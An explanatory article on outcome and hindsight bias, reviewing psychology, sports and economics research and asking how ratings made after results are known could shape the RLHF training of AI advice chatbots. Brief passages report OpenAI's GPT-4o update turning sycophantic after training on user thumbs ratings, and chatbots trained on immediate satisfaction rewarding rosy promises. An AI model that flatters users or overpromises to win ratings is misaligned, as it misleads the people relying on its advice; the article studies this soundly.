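# Outcome bias in hindsight ratings of advice and decisions

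## What is outcome bias, and how does it reach an AI advisor's training?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome gives the rater no new information about the decision's quality. For example, a doctor recommends an operation with good odds, and the patient dies. A colleague who had read the same file and accepted the same odds now thinks less of the recommendation. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1980s, in judgments of medical decisions and simple gambles. It matters for AI advisors because developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, and people ask those chatbots for advice whose results appear only later. When raters know how the advice turned out, their ratings can partly reflect luck, and the chatbot is then trained on those ratings.

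### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, consider the difference between a good decision and a good result basic. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." Edwards reasoned that every real decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds when it is made.

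According to *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, a lottery winner deserves congratulations for being lucky but no credit for predicting the result. If anything, winners and losers alike deserve blame for playing, since lottery tickets lose money on average. The paper adds that a fair evaluator also counts information that the decision maker could have obtained but didn't. Someone who buys a house without an inspection, for example, can't use ignorance of the rot as an excuse. An assessment based only on what the decision maker knew or should have found out is an ex-ante judgment, while an assessment by someone who has seen the result is a hindsight rating.

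The distinction applies to machines too. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) rejects scoring language models' choices by their outcomes, because such a score partly measures how uncertain events happened to turn out, which the decision maker can't control. Helzner allows this scoring only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker had good incentives and enough information to learn the true odds.

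### Who knew what

A rater who looks at results is not necessarily biased. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who holds it:

- Actor Information: what only the decision maker knew, at the time of the decision.
- Judge Information: what only the evaluator knows, at the time of the evaluation. In the cases that matter here it includes the result.
- Joint Information: what both of them know.

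A result can be a clue to information that the decision-maker had and the judge did not. Baron and Hershey raise this concern about an earlier experiment in which nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed rail down. If the patient fell out of bed, a judge might reasonably infer that the patient had not been alert and that the colleague could have noticed this. A lower rating after the fall would therefore not prove outcome bias.

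To prove outcome bias, an experimenter has to give the judge everything relevant that the decision maker knew, plus the result. If the result still affects how the judge rates the quality of the decision, that effect is outcome bias. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version and the man dies in the other, but the rest of the text is identical. A later experiment ruled out some remaining alternative explanations by specifying that the physician never performs the operation, doesn't choose who does, and has no relevant information beyond what the judge can read. For gambles, the experimenters told people to imagine a fair roulette wheel. People still rated decisions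 higher when the results were good, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same in a far larger sample.

The wording of the question also matters. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking behind the decision. If they had asked how much punishment the physician deserved, someone judging the case might have had sound reasons to weigh the harm. Likewise, a client who has lost money can answer no to "Are you satisfied?" without making a mistake, but it is a mistake to read that answer as a grade for the advice.

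### The neighbouring error: hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who have learned a result to think that it had been more probable than it seemed beforehand. The founding experiments appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which ending had happened. Each group was given a different ending, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated from the passage how probable each ending had been. In one sample, students who weren't given an ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. In all 24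 such comparisons, students who had read that an ending happened gave it a higher probability than students who weren't given one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The wider literature is more favourable. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings.

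Baron and Hershey describe two ways a result can affect the rating of a decision. It can raise the judge's estimate of how probable the result had been, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly. If the heart patient dies, a judge who now insists that the risk must have been well above 8% shows hindsight bias, while one who accepts the 8% but still rates the decision lower because of the death shows outcome bias. The experimenters stated the probabilities to rule out the first effect and test whether the result still changed the ratings. In ordinary life, both biases can push a rating in the same direction, but a rater who remembers the odds correctly can still show outcome bias.

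### How ratings become training

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer chatbots towards answers that people prefer. They start with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes one or more answers to a prompt, and a judge either scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually train on comparisons. They can turn scores into comparisons by pairing the top-scored answer to a prompt with a lower-scored one. On some rating forms, judges also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers have often kept only which answer won.

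The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula, which for two answers A and B to the same prompt reads:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts an even split between them. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that judges will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

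The developer then uses those scores to train the advisor. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the advisor directly on the same comparisons.

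The formula has no term for what happened after the user took the advice. The reward model scores only a prompt and an answer, so in this scheme a result can affect the advisor only through the judge's choice. One judge may prefer answer A because its reasoning was sound, and another because the plan it recommended happened to work. Both judges produce the same entry in the training data. An outcome-conditioned label is an entry from a judge who knew the result.

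### Where a result can enter

Labels based on how a user's decision worked out seem to have been rare in commercial practice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote that, to their knowledge, companies trained their advice chatbots on users' immediate satisfaction, not on whether their decisions worked out. Outcomes can still influence training in several ways.

The simplest route is a rating that a user gives after acting on an answer. Many chat products let users mark answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and someone who bought a used car on a chatbot's recommendation might return to give a thumbs-down when the gearbox fails. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs data as a reward signal in an update to its model GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI suspected that users' ratings had favoured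 agreeable answers, and its account doesn't mention how the advice turned out. But OpenAI also defended the signal because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and a developer can't tell from the click alone whether the advice was bad or the user was unlucky.

A developer could also send out a follow-up survey. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a similar method to study users. The study recruited 1,400 American adults and assigned most of them to have 12 conversations with an AI system about personal problems over three weeks. Surveys during that period asked, among other things, what participants had done based on the advice. A developer who also asked how those actions had turned out, and attached the ratings to the original conversations, would have hindsight ratings to use in training.

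Liang and colleagues had found that on-the-spot ratings rewarded rosy promises, so they simulated the result instead of waiting for it. In their shopping task, a language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and then picks one of three products or none. A simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's need. The judge, also a language model, chooses the better of two such interactions only after the simulation. The researchers gathered 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used 10,000 of them for training.

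In Baron and Hershey's classification, the product features are Actor Information, because the chatbot can see the full table of them and the customer can't. A customer who was promised a television with 8K resolution and finds that it doesn't have it has learned something about the advice, unlike a customer whose working television is destroyed by a freak power surge.

The shopping task also shows that the judge can be an AI model. According to Lambert, many teams new to the method use feedback from AI models instead of human data. An outcome reaches a model judge when it appears in the text being assessed, for example in a simulated ending or a conversation where the user returns to report a loss.

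### Three plans

Suppose a user asks an advisor which of three plans to put some money into, and cares only about how much each plan makes on average. For this user, the measure of a plan is its expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. (A user whom a $1,000 loss would ruin could reasonably rank the plans differently.) The advisor, the user and any later rater all know the odds, so there is no Actor Information, and a rater can learn nothing about the quality of the advice from the result.

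Steady gains $300 for certain, so its expected value is $300. Frequent Winner gains $600 with probability 0.6 and loses $1,000 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is $360 − $400 = −$40. Long Shot gains $3,000 with probability 0.2 and loses $100 with probability 0.8, so its expected value is $600 − $80 = $520.

| Plan | Expected value | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $300 | gains $300 (certain) | none possible |
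| Frequent Winner | −$40 | gains $600 (60%) | loses $1,000 (40%) |
| Long Shot | $520 | gains $3,000 (20%) | loses $100 (80%) |

On the odds, Long Shot is the best advice and Steady comes next. Frequent Winner is worse than leaving the money alone.

Recommending Steady looks the same every time. Recommending Frequent Winner is poor advice whatever the result, but the advisor looks shrewd when it makes twice as much as Steady and reckless when it turns out badly. Long Shot is the best of the three recommendations. The advice looks inspired when Long Shot makes ten times as much as Steady, but four times in five it leaves the user $400 worse off than Steady would have, and then the advice looks foolish.

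If the two gambles are independent, the most likely outcome is a win for Frequent Winner and a loss for Long Shot, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A rater who ranks by payoff then puts Frequent Winner first, Steady second and Long Shot last, the reverse of their order by expected value.

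## How much do results change people's ratings of the same decision?

Ranking the three plans purely by payoff would be extreme. Most people also consider the odds and the reasoning, so the result only partly determines their rating. Psychologists have measured how much a result changes ratings by using paired stories like the two versions of the heart bypass case. Economists have looked for the same effect in professional sport, where luck sometimes determines who wins.

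### Surgery and simple gambles

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Zero meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Each student rated two versions of a case, one with a good ending and one with a bad ending, with other cases in between. A physician who chose a heart bypass got an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the ending was good.

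Students gave both versions the same rating in 46.4% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44.3%, and rated the failure higher in 9.3%. Many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, so asking the same person twice probably made the bias look smaller. Students might also have suspected that a physician knew more than was in the text, but a gap of 0.48 remained in the cases where the patient made the choice.

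A second experiment, with 41 students and a finer scale from −30 to 30, tested whether the bias arises because a result draws attention to certain arguments. A death on the operating table, for example, may make the risk of surgery seem like a stronger argument against it. Baron and Hershey asked students how important each argument for and against the decision was. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave relatively more weight to the favourable arguments after a success. This didn't happen when the patient had chosen surgery, or in cases about whether to run a diagnostic test. But ratings of those decisions still differed with the result, by 4.15 points for the patients' choices and 3.50 for the tests, so shifted attention can explain only part of the bias.

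In the third experiment, 40 students rated 16 choices about money. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students gave his decision to gamble an average rating of 7.5 (correct) when he won and −6.5 (incorrect) when he lost. Across the four pairs of this kind, ratings were 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss.

Students' ratings also depended on the outcome of the option the man turned down. If he took the $200 and learned that the gamble would have lost, they rated his choice 15.1. If he learned that it would have won, the rating fell to 9.3, although he received $200 both times. The average gap for options not taken was 5.03 points. The bias can therefore affect ratings of safe advice too. A user who followed a recommendation of Steady and then saw Long Shot pay out could rate the advice lower.

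### Would you trust this person again?

The fourth experiment came closest to testing how people rate an advisor. In its cases, a patient who couldn't decide asked the physician, who knew the patient would accept the advice. Besides rating the decision, 29 students predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. For each kind of rating, Baron and Hershey kept only the responses of students who said afterwards that the result shouldn't affect it.

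The gaps were small, at 2.90 points for the decision and 3.41 for competence. In 62% of the pairs, the two competence predictions were identical. Some of the students who thought results should count treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

Students in all four experiments had seen both endings, which might have suggested to them that the ending mattered. In the fifth, Baron and Hershey gave each of 111 students in Baron's decision-making course only one version. Each participant imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. An ordinary deck was half red, and a "mystery deck" had an unknown mix. In half of the versions, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one.

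Whether that switch was wise depends on the first card. A winning red card suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards than black, so the student should stay with it, while a losing black card suggests the opposite, so the student should switch. The student who lost and switched therefore made a better choice than the student who won and switched.

Participants said how much they would have to be paid, or would pay, to let this student choose for them again. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing after reading the story and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The difference in quality was subtle, and only a few participants mentioned that one could learn from the mystery deck. When the other student started with the ordinary deck, where there was nothing to learn from the first card,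 the result still mattered, but fewer people changed their answers. Across all four versions, 67 of the 111 participants didn't change their answers.

### One ending per person

The first experiment had only 20 participants, so its estimates were imprecise. Aiyer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment online with 692 people, after publicly registering their predictions and analysis plan. They used only the heart bypass case. Each person read one of four versions, in which either the patient or the physician made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

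On the original scale from −3 to 3, the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a gap of 1.11 before rounding. Physicians' ratings averaged 1.81 and 0.45, and patients' averaged 1.76 and 0.90. The researchers also reported the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. It was 1.10 for physicians, above the 0.8 threshold that psychologists conventionally use for a large difference, and 0.77 for patients, just below it.

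Someone who reads only one ending can't compare it with the other, and will find it harder to guess what the experimenters are testing. The results from this design therefore show that the bias doesn't depend on seeing both endings. The design is also closer to ordinary feedback, since a user who rates advice after acting on it has seen only one result.

It is less clear that the bias is larger in this design. The original experiment found effect sizes of 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases, but its participants rated both versions, so the estimates aren't directly comparable. Aiyer and colleagues also had participants answer questions about the story before rating the decision, including whether the operation had succeeded. That may have drawn extra attention to the result.

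The table below divides each gap by the length of its scale. The comparison is rough, because the scales carried different labels.

| What people rated | Scale | Average gap | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions, first experiment | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 11.7% |
| Physicians' choice of surgery, second experiment | −30 to 30 | 4.97 | 8.3% |
| Gambles that won or lost | −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 16.5% |
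| Choices after learning what the other option would have paid | −30 to 30 | 5.03 | 8.4% |
| Physicians' decisions for patients who asked for advice | −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 4.8% |
| The same physicians' future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 3.4% |
| Heart bypass, Aiyer and colleagues | −3 to 3 | 1.11 | 18.5% |

Neither team had anyone rate the bypass without knowing the result, so it is unclear from their data whether raters give too much credit after a success, too much blame after a failure, or both. Coin-guessing experiments described by Chicago Booth suggest that failure has the larger effect. Wrong guesses lowered participants' expectations of their future guesses more than correct ones raised them. But the participants were judging themselves, and raters may treat someone else's bad luck differently.

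### People who say that results shouldn't count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether they ought to take the result into account. Seven said no, although they had rated successes higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but each of these four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Aiyer and colleagues found the same pattern among the 44 participants who said that the result probably or definitely shouldn't count. Those who read about a success rated the decision 1.71 on average, compared with 0.96 for those who read about a failure. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain (d = 0.64, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08).

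But those 44 were about 6% of the sample. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer to whether the result should count was above 4 in all four versions. So most people in the replication weren't breaking a rule they accepted. They may have thought a good decision is one that works, or they may have been defending the rating they had just given. Baron and Hershey's small group of students is a poor guide to what the public believes about this.

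Participants' written reasons make the larger gap for physicians harder to interpret. Forty-eight people raised ethical concerns, and 45 of them had read a version in which the physician decided. Many of them thought the choice belonged to the patient. This objection applies equally whether the operation succeeds or fails, but 29 people raised it after a failure and only 16 after a success. Some may have disliked the result before they thought of the objection.

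### When the odds differ too

Most of these experiments compared ratings of the same decision after different results. Anyone who trains an advisor on ratings also needs to know whether raters who have seen the result can still tell a good bet from a bad one. In *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, Mowen varied the odds and the result separately.

Mowen's participants imagined living below a dam during heavy rain. The first study had 85 business students. In it, the dam's manager could either release water early, which would certainly flood 400 homes, or hold it back, which would flood all 600 homes if the rain continued and none if it stopped. He always held it back. The chance of more rain was one in three, two in three or four in five, so the expected loss from waiting was 200, 400 or 480 homes. By that measure, waiting was better than releasing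 the water in the first version, equally good in the second and worse in the third.

The result affected all six of the students' ratings, including the quality of the decision and the manager's competence. The odds had no clear effect on those two ratings. The manager got his highest average rating for the decision when he took the bad bet and the sky cleared. Mowen called this pattern a "hero effect", although the statistical evidence for it was weak. The students had noticed the odds, because the odds affected what they said they would have done in the manager's place.

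In the second study, 109 adults from clubs and churches read a simpler version, in which early release would flood 300 homes and the chance of more rain was either one in three (a good bet) or two in three (a bad bet). They rated the two bets about equally after a dry day, but rated the bad bet lower after a flood. If users treat an AI advisor's recommendations in the same way, they will give good and bad gambles about equal credit after a win, and those ratings will reveal little about whether the gamble was worth taking.

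The main weakness is that participants weren't neutral judges. In the second study, people who read about the flood were told that it had nearly destroyed their own home and would cost them about $25,000, while the odds were presented only as numbers. An independent reviewer might pay more attention to the odds, but a user who has lost money on an AI system's advice is in much the same position as Mowen's residents.

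### Paying for lucky predictions

People don't risk any money when they rate an adviser on a questionnaire, so their ratings may exaggerate how much they trust a lucky one. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014), participants had to spend money to see predictions in advance. The researchers gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore five sealed envelopes each, with a prediction for one coin flip in every envelope. Participants supplied the coins, and some volunteered to flip them. Before betting on each flip, participants could pay 10 tokens to see the prediction. Those who didn't pay opened the envelope for free after the flip, so everyone could see whether the prediction had been right.

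The researchers predicted heads for about half of the participants and tails for the other half, then split each group again in the next round. This guaranteed that some participants would see only correct predictions, however the coins landed, and 23 saw four in a row.

The main analysis left out the 55 people who bought the first prediction, before they had seen any record. Among the others, about 9% bought the next prediction after one correct prediction and 43% after four. Only about 1% to 4% of people who had seen some right and some wrong predictions bought. Demand also rose, to 17%, after four wrong predictions in a row, perhaps because some people planned to bet the other way. Buyers staked more on the coin than non-buyers. People who did well on a test of probability were about as susceptible as everyone else.

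The weak point is that nobody told participants where the predictions in the envelopes came from, though they could see that the coins were fair. After four correct predictions in a row, a sensible person might suspect a trick and decide that a look was worth 10 tokens. In Baron and Hershey's terms, whoever wrote the predictions might have had Actor Information.

Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) tested this explanation in *When Transparency Fails* by repeating the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. Of the participants who knew nothing about the source of the predictions, 36.3% bought a prediction after four correct ones. Before the first flip, another group saw a diagram of how the researchers would divide up the predictions. In this group, 16% bought one after four correct predictions, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect of a streak from zero. Much of the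 original effect therefore seems to depend on people not knowing how the predictions were made.

The explanation worked less well when the 10 tokens went to charity. Among people who had seen the diagram and could donate in exchange for a prediction, 27.9% donated after two hits and 45.5% after four. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some of them hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. But only 44 participants, spread over four groups, saw four hits, so each percentage for that stage represents about 11 people.

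The two experiments suggest different risks for advisors. A user who can see that a forecast is a guess may not be very impressed when it comes true. But people who ask for advice on shares or house prices usually can't see how it was produced, and that was the condition in which a lucky streak led people to buy the most predictions. Aiyer and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues, in which people's trust in financial agents depended on the results of risky investments even when chance alone had determined them.

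### Coaches, footballers and peer reviewers

Professional coaches, unlike most laboratory participants, have long experience of the decisions they rate and a strong reason to get the ratings right. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists Lefgren, Platt and Price studied how basketball coaches react to narrow results. A team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one, so a coach learns almost nothing from whether a close game was won or lost. But across more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*.

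The economists also looked at how coaches respond to luck, using opponents' free throws. These shots are unguarded, so a team can't affect what share of them go in. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reports that when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach became half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but a coach who judged only his own team's play would show none. The economists' model estimated that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season, according to their university, BYU.

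Meier, Flepp and Franck repeated the NBA analysis in *Replication* (2023) and got the same result. They also found the pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

The main difficulty is that a new line-up doesn't directly measure how the coach rates the old one. A coach who thinks the old line-up was fine may still change it because owners and fans expect some response to a defeat. He is then protecting himself from other people's outcome bias. The data can't distinguish him from a coach who has changed his mind.

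*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) studied ratings in football by comparing shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots from similar positions that hit it and stayed out. A tiny difference in where the ball strikes the post decides whether it goes in, so players who scored and players who didn't had performed about equally well on average. The two economists collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the frame of the goal, and the ball bounced away in 10,679 of them, according to their article in The Conversation.

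The University of Technology Sydney (2019) reported that the lucky scorers still got higher ratings from journalists and fans, and significantly more playing time in the next match. Luck helped most when the goal was critical to the match result and when the player wasn't yet established in the team. People may rely more on results when they know little else about a person, which would explain the larger effect for less established players. If so, ratings of a new advisor would also depend more on results.

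A journalist who gives the scorer a higher mark isn't necessarily wrong, because the mark may be for the player's contribution to the match, which includes the goal. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because a lucky bounce in the last match hardly helps a manager predict who will play well in the next one. Both studies also concern performance at least as much as choice, so they support the laboratory findings on decisions only indirectly.

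Peer reviewers seem to be susceptible to outcome bias too. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated research paper. Both versions had the same methods, but one reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. Some may have thought a positive finding would be more useful to readers, which is a defensible reason to publish a paper but isn't evidence that the study was well designed.

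## When is a result fair evidence about a decision?

Experimenters who study outcome bias try to leave the judge with nothing to learn from the result, but outside the laboratory results are often informative. Baron and Hershey accept a bad decision as a reasonable first hypothesis for someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost. They say results are most useful when the decision maker knew much more than the judge does, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. For example, a surgeon can describe every operation as a sensible risk, but would find a high death rate harder to explain away.

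### How far a result should change the judge's mind

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a result should change the estimated probability that a recommendation was good. Suppose half of an advisor's recommendations are good, and good ones succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 50%. A judge knows only whether a recommendation succeeded, not the reasoning behind it.

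Out of 200 recommendations, 100 are good and 80 of those succeed. The other 100 are bad and 50 of those succeed. A success is therefore one of 130, of which 80 were good. A failure is one of 70, of which 20 were good. In symbols:

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

The judge started at 50%, so a success adds 12 percentage points and a failure subtracts 21. A failure changes the judge's estimate more here because good recommendations rarely fail. A judge who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes is therefore not necessarily biased.

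The more a judge knows about a decision, the less its result should affect their rating. If a judge has read the reasoning and is 90% sure that the recommendation was good, a failure should lower that to 78%, but a judge who starts at 99% should still be about 98% sure. A judge who knows the options, the odds and what the user wanted can work out whether the advice was good, so the result should not change their rating at all. Long Shot, the best of the three plans described earlier, loses money four times in five. Anyone who has seen those odds knew a loss was likely, so the loss is no reason to think less of the recommendation.

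Success can even be evidence that an advisor recommended the worse plan. Suppose a judge knows that the advisor was equally likely to recommend Long Shot, the better plan, or Frequent Winner, and hears only that the user made money. Frequent Winner makes money 60% of the time and Long Shot 20%, so the chance that the advisor recommended Long Shot falls from 50% to 25%. If the user lost money, that chance rises from 50% to 67%. A judge who also hears the amount can be certain which plan the advisor recommended, because only Long Shot pays $3,000.

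In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to the question of when people are justified in judging decisions by their outcomes. They criticised earlier research for failing to establish that this was a bias, and had made a similar criticism of the bed-rail experiment in 1988.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of a fallacy called affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary fallacy is concluding that it rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet. In the probabilistic version, someone concludes that a decision was probably good because good decisions usually succeed and this one succeeded. Bayes' rule avoids the fallacy because it also requires the success rate of bad decisions and the share of decisions that are good. If bad recommendations also succeeded 80% of the time, the judge's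 estimate that the recommendation was good would stay at 50% after a success. If only one recommendation in ten were good, a success would raise that estimate from 10% to only 15%. Lipshitz also argued, correctly, that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias, but a developer who wants to train on the judgments does have to settle it.

A result can also help with the next decision without changing how the last one should be rated. The first card from the mystery deck, for example, helped in deciding whether to draw from it again. Likewise, if the 8% death rate for a heart operation is only a rough estimate, a death is a reason to raise it slightly for the next patient. That doesn't mean the physician was wrong to rely on 8%.

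### Four parts of a hindsight rating

Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two flats, and the user rates the advice after living there for six months. At least four things can affect that rating.

Some flaws in a decision can be seen before the result is known. If a user states a budget and the chatbot recommends a flat that costs more, anyone reading the conversation can mark the advice down that day. The result may later remind the user of the mistake, but nobody needs the result to find it.

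The user may also have been unlucky. If a pipe bursts in the flat above and ruins the furniture, that has no bearing on the advice, because nobody could have predicted it from the information available.

A result can also be fair evidence when it reveals a fact that the advisor knew or should have found. Suppose the listing that the user pasted into the conversation mentioned a year of building work next door, but the chatbot left this out of its summary. The user discovers the omission when the drilling starts. A lower rating is justified, and the user might never have given it without the result.

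Finally, users learn more about what they want by living with a choice. Someone who asked for a quiet street and a garden may get both and then find that living near friends matters more. The advice was sound given what the user had asked for, unless a good advisor would have asked about friends. The user's rating is still useful, because it can help the advisor improve the next recommendation for this user and find questions to ask other people. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge can't learn from an outcome what the decision maker valued at the time. The user's discovery is consistent with this, because it concerns what the user values now.

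Of these four parts, only luck is noise, but a two-star rating doesn't separate it from the others. If a developer hides the result from raters, the burst pipe can't affect the score, but raters also lose the chance to learn about the building work or the user's change of mind.

It can also be hard to separate luck from facts that the advisor should have found. The distinction depends on how much checking was reasonable at the time, and hindsight bias can distort that judgment. Once the drilling has started, searching local planning notices seems an obvious precaution, even if nobody would normally do it before renting a flat.

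With the three investment plans, only decision quality and luck are left, because everyone knows the odds and what the user wants.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists have a different reason for letting results count. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent to do a job. The principal can't see how hard the agent chooses to work, only a payoff that depends on both effort and chance.

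A fixed wage gives the agent no financial reason to work hard. Pay that depends on results provides one, but it also exposes the agent to luck. Since the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to offer more on average to make the job acceptable. The best contract balances the stronger incentive against this extra pay. If the principal could see the agent's effort, pay wouldn't have to depend on results to motivate the agent. A principal who doesn't mind risk could then pay a fixed wage for the agreed effort and penalise anything less, and the result wouldn't affect the agent's pay.

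Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel Prize lecture, gives the formula for a simple case in which the agent chooses between high and low effort and the principal wants high effort:

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the agent's pay after result x, and u′ is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from one more dollar. f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of that result under high and low effort (or probability densities, if the result can take any value in a range). The constants λ and μ are positive and depend on the rest of the problem. The left side rises with pay because each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more.

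If a result is equally likely under high and low effort, the bracket is zero and the agent gets a baseline wage. The agent gets a bonus for a result that is more likely under high effort and a penalty for one that is more likely under low effort. Suppose high effort succeeds 80% of the time and low effort 50%. The bracket is then 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 after a success and 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 after a failure, so failure is the stronger evidence, as in the Bayesian example.

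This model leads to the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell both published in 1979. An additional measure can improve the contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the existing measures don't. Suppose a homeowner buys burglary insurance. Better locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The policy should therefore make the owner pay a fixed amount after any break-in, to encourage them to fit good locks, and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

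The 1979 paper applies the same reasoning to a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. He is responsible for some parts but can't control others. If the principal can tell which part failed, then for the same running time, the repairman should earn more when the failed part was one he couldn't control than when it was one of his own.

The principle can justify tying pay to results without justifying rating advice by its results. In the model, the principal already knows that the contract will induce high effort, so there is nothing left to infer when the result arrives. Holmström calls it "quite surprising" that the best contract nevertheless looks as if the principal were drawing inferences from the result. The principal knows that an agent who loses a bonus through bad luck has worked hard. The contract includes the penalty because the prospect of it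 encourages that work. A hospital could therefore have good reason to link a surgeon's pay to survival rates and still have no reason to rate a particular decision lower because the patient died.

Whether a result is fair evidence also depends on what is hidden from the rater. A rater can usually read everything a chatbot told the user, so much of the "action" is visible. The rater may not know whether the chatbot checked its facts or left out something important, and a result can be evidence about that. But if the rater also knows the options, the odds and what the user wanted, nothing relevant to the quality of the advice is hidden. In that case, the incentive argument and Bayes' rule both imply that the result should not affect the rating.

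The model also doesn't describe an AI advisor in training very closely. Holmström notes that the conflict between incentives and risk vanishes when the agent doesn't mind risk. The principal can then give the agent the whole payoff, minus a fixed fee, and the agent will choose the best level of effort. A training method that maximises average reward is closer to this case than to that of a risk-averse employee. However, the comparison holds only if the reward rises and falls in proportion to the user's actual gains and losses, and a satisfaction rating might not.

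Holmström's later work on jobs with several tasks gives another reason for caution. A salesperson, for example, may have to sell products and also protect the firm's reputation. The firm can count sales exactly but has to judge reputation from customer feedback, which is selective. Unhappy customers complain more often, some people have had a bad day, and important customers may not have time to respond. Strong rewards for sales then draw effort away from reputation, so the firm may do better with weaker rewards. Advice has a similar problem because it is easier to record whether an investment made money than whether the user understood the risk.

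But filtering out all luck can be a mistake too. Holmström argues against completely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because that would distort their investment decisions. An advisor also influences how much risk a user takes, so a rater who treated every market loss as bad luck would excuse an advisor that told a pensioner to put everything into one company's shares.

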